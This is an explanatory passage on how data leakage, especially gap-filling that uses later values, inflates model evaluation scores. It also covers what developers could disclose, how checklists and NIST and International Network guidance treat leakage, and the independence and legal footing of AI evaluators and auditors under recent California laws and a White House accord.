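Outsiders can check the premises only if the developer discloses enough of the data and the method.

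| Item | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Raw data with every gap marked | Which values somebody measured and which are fills |
| Time stamps for each event, its first publication and its revisions | Whether a forecaster could have had the value |
| Imputation code, including saved constants | Whether fills use later values or the outcome |
| The split rule, with the units and dates in each part | Whether the test matches the intended use |
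| Scores under alternative fills | How much the result depends on the choice of fill |
| Failed checks, including those since repaired | What the developer tried before reporting the score |

Scoring a model with different ways of filling gaps in the data takes little work and can show how much the result depends on the method. Suppose the early-warning model scores 0.88 with interpolation, 0.86 with carry-forward and 0.84 with gaps left blank. Interpolation needs the next reading, which the hospital doesn't have yet, so nobody could run the system that scored 0.88. If the hospital will use carry-forward, the relevant score is 0.86. If its software leaves gaps blank, the relevant score is 0.84 and the model fails the requirement.

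Failed checks matter because a developer who repairs a pipeline several times can keep whichever version scores best. In Roth's experiments, a similar choice among model configurations raised the AUC by 0.040, more than the 0.03 by which the early-warning model exceeds its requirement.

Full publication is often impossible. Hospital records are private, and details of a test for dangerous abilities could help an attacker. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) advise organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and expect internal documentation to be more thorough. The guidance is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and following it is voluntary.

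For leakage, auditors could reasonably publish the split rule, the share of values missing, the scores under different ways of filling in those values, and the checks that failed, since none of these needs to identify a patient. Only the auditor would receive the raw records, time stamps and code. The public report should state which checks the auditor ran on this confidential material, since readers can't repeat them.

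### What checklists and official guidance ask for

Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University proposed model info sheets, which researchers would complete when they base a scientific claim on a model's performance. The sheets address all eight types of leakage in their survey, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the sheets would have exposed the leakage in each of the civil war papers. That is plausible if researchers understand their own pipeline. But a team that doesn't know its imputation function uses the outcome could fill in the sheet wrongly, and a reader couldn't detect the error without the code.

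REFORMS is a broader checklist of 32 items for science based on machine learning. It covers how much data is missing, how the researchers prepared the data, and whether they kept training and test data separate throughout.

| Document | Missing data | Time order |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheets | Covers imputation as a preparation step that can mix training and test data | Covers test data that predate the training data |
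| REFORMS | Asks how much is missing and how researchers prepared the data | Warns against splitting a time series at random |
| International Network guidance | Has no advice on filling gaps; evaluators should document faults and consider rerunning the affected parts | Has no advice on splitting by date; warns about models trained on test questions |

A two-sided fill inside the test period could get past all three unless somebody asks separately whether each filled value was a legitimate input.

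The International Network's guidance doesn't cover gaps because it concerns automated tests of language models, which are mostly sets of questions with no missing inputs. A developer therefore can't cite compliance with it as evidence that a time-ordered benchmark is free of leakage.

The guidance is much stronger on another kind of leakage, in which evaluators adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score. The network recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It treats these shares as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions matters more.

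Separate sets remove one source of inflation but can make the score less precise. A benchmark with 500 questions would keep 100 to 150 for the final evaluation. At a score of 0.88, the 95% margin of error would then be 0.05 to 0.06, which is too wide to show that the system meets a requirement of 0.85. The network also advises evaluators to use a power analysis to calculate how many questions they need to detect a given difference.

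The guidance does not address whether a score supports a claim, because interpreting results is outside its scope. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft the agency released in January 2026 has a section on analysing and reporting results. Like the guidance, the draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle. The International Network notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions. A score raised by leakage would fail that standard on any reasonable reading, but a general validity requirement doesn't specify that evaluators must check when a laboratory result arrived.

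Another official approach is to keep the test data hidden until the evaluation, as in the NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This protects against training on the test data but doesn't correct faults in the data. If an organiser had interpolated a hidden table, every model would receive the leaked values and no outsider could inspect them, so someone independent of the organiser should audit the hidden data.

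### Who audits, and with what access

The change-the-future test requires the raw records and working code, so an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't run it. To check whether a pretrained model's training data included the outcomes, an auditor also needs that data or a reliable account of its dates. An auditor with less access can still do useful work, but her report should list the assumptions she couldn't check.

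More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the signatories want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. Equal access would be a large improvement, but it would help with leakage audits only to the extent that the safety employees can examine the training data.

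The main conflict of interest is that evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told the broadcaster that evaluators talk about being careful so that companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

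Leakage audits are particularly exposed to this pressure because their results depend so much on the auditor's choices. An auditor can pick cut dates outside the gaps, set a loose tolerance or test too few cases, and then truthfully report that she found no leak. Committing to those choices in writing before the audit would help, as would giving the material to a second auditor.

Legal requirements could also help. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether the state should also define an adequate audit. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. For leakage, the minimum might be a signed statement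 that training and test data were separate.

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying out its voluntary September accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December to monitor model safety. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

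The accord's published terms don't expressly cover whether evaluations are valid. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, names no auditors and imposes no penalties. The accord also doesn't specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

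An auditor could reasonably interpret these terms to include leakage. If the data used to measure a misuse detection system's error rate contained later information, the company doesn't know whether the system works as intended. But another auditor could confirm only that the system was switched on and that staff responded to its alarms, and still claim to have met the terms. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If those standards required evidence of each detection system's accuracy, including when its test inputs became available, auditors would have something definite to check.
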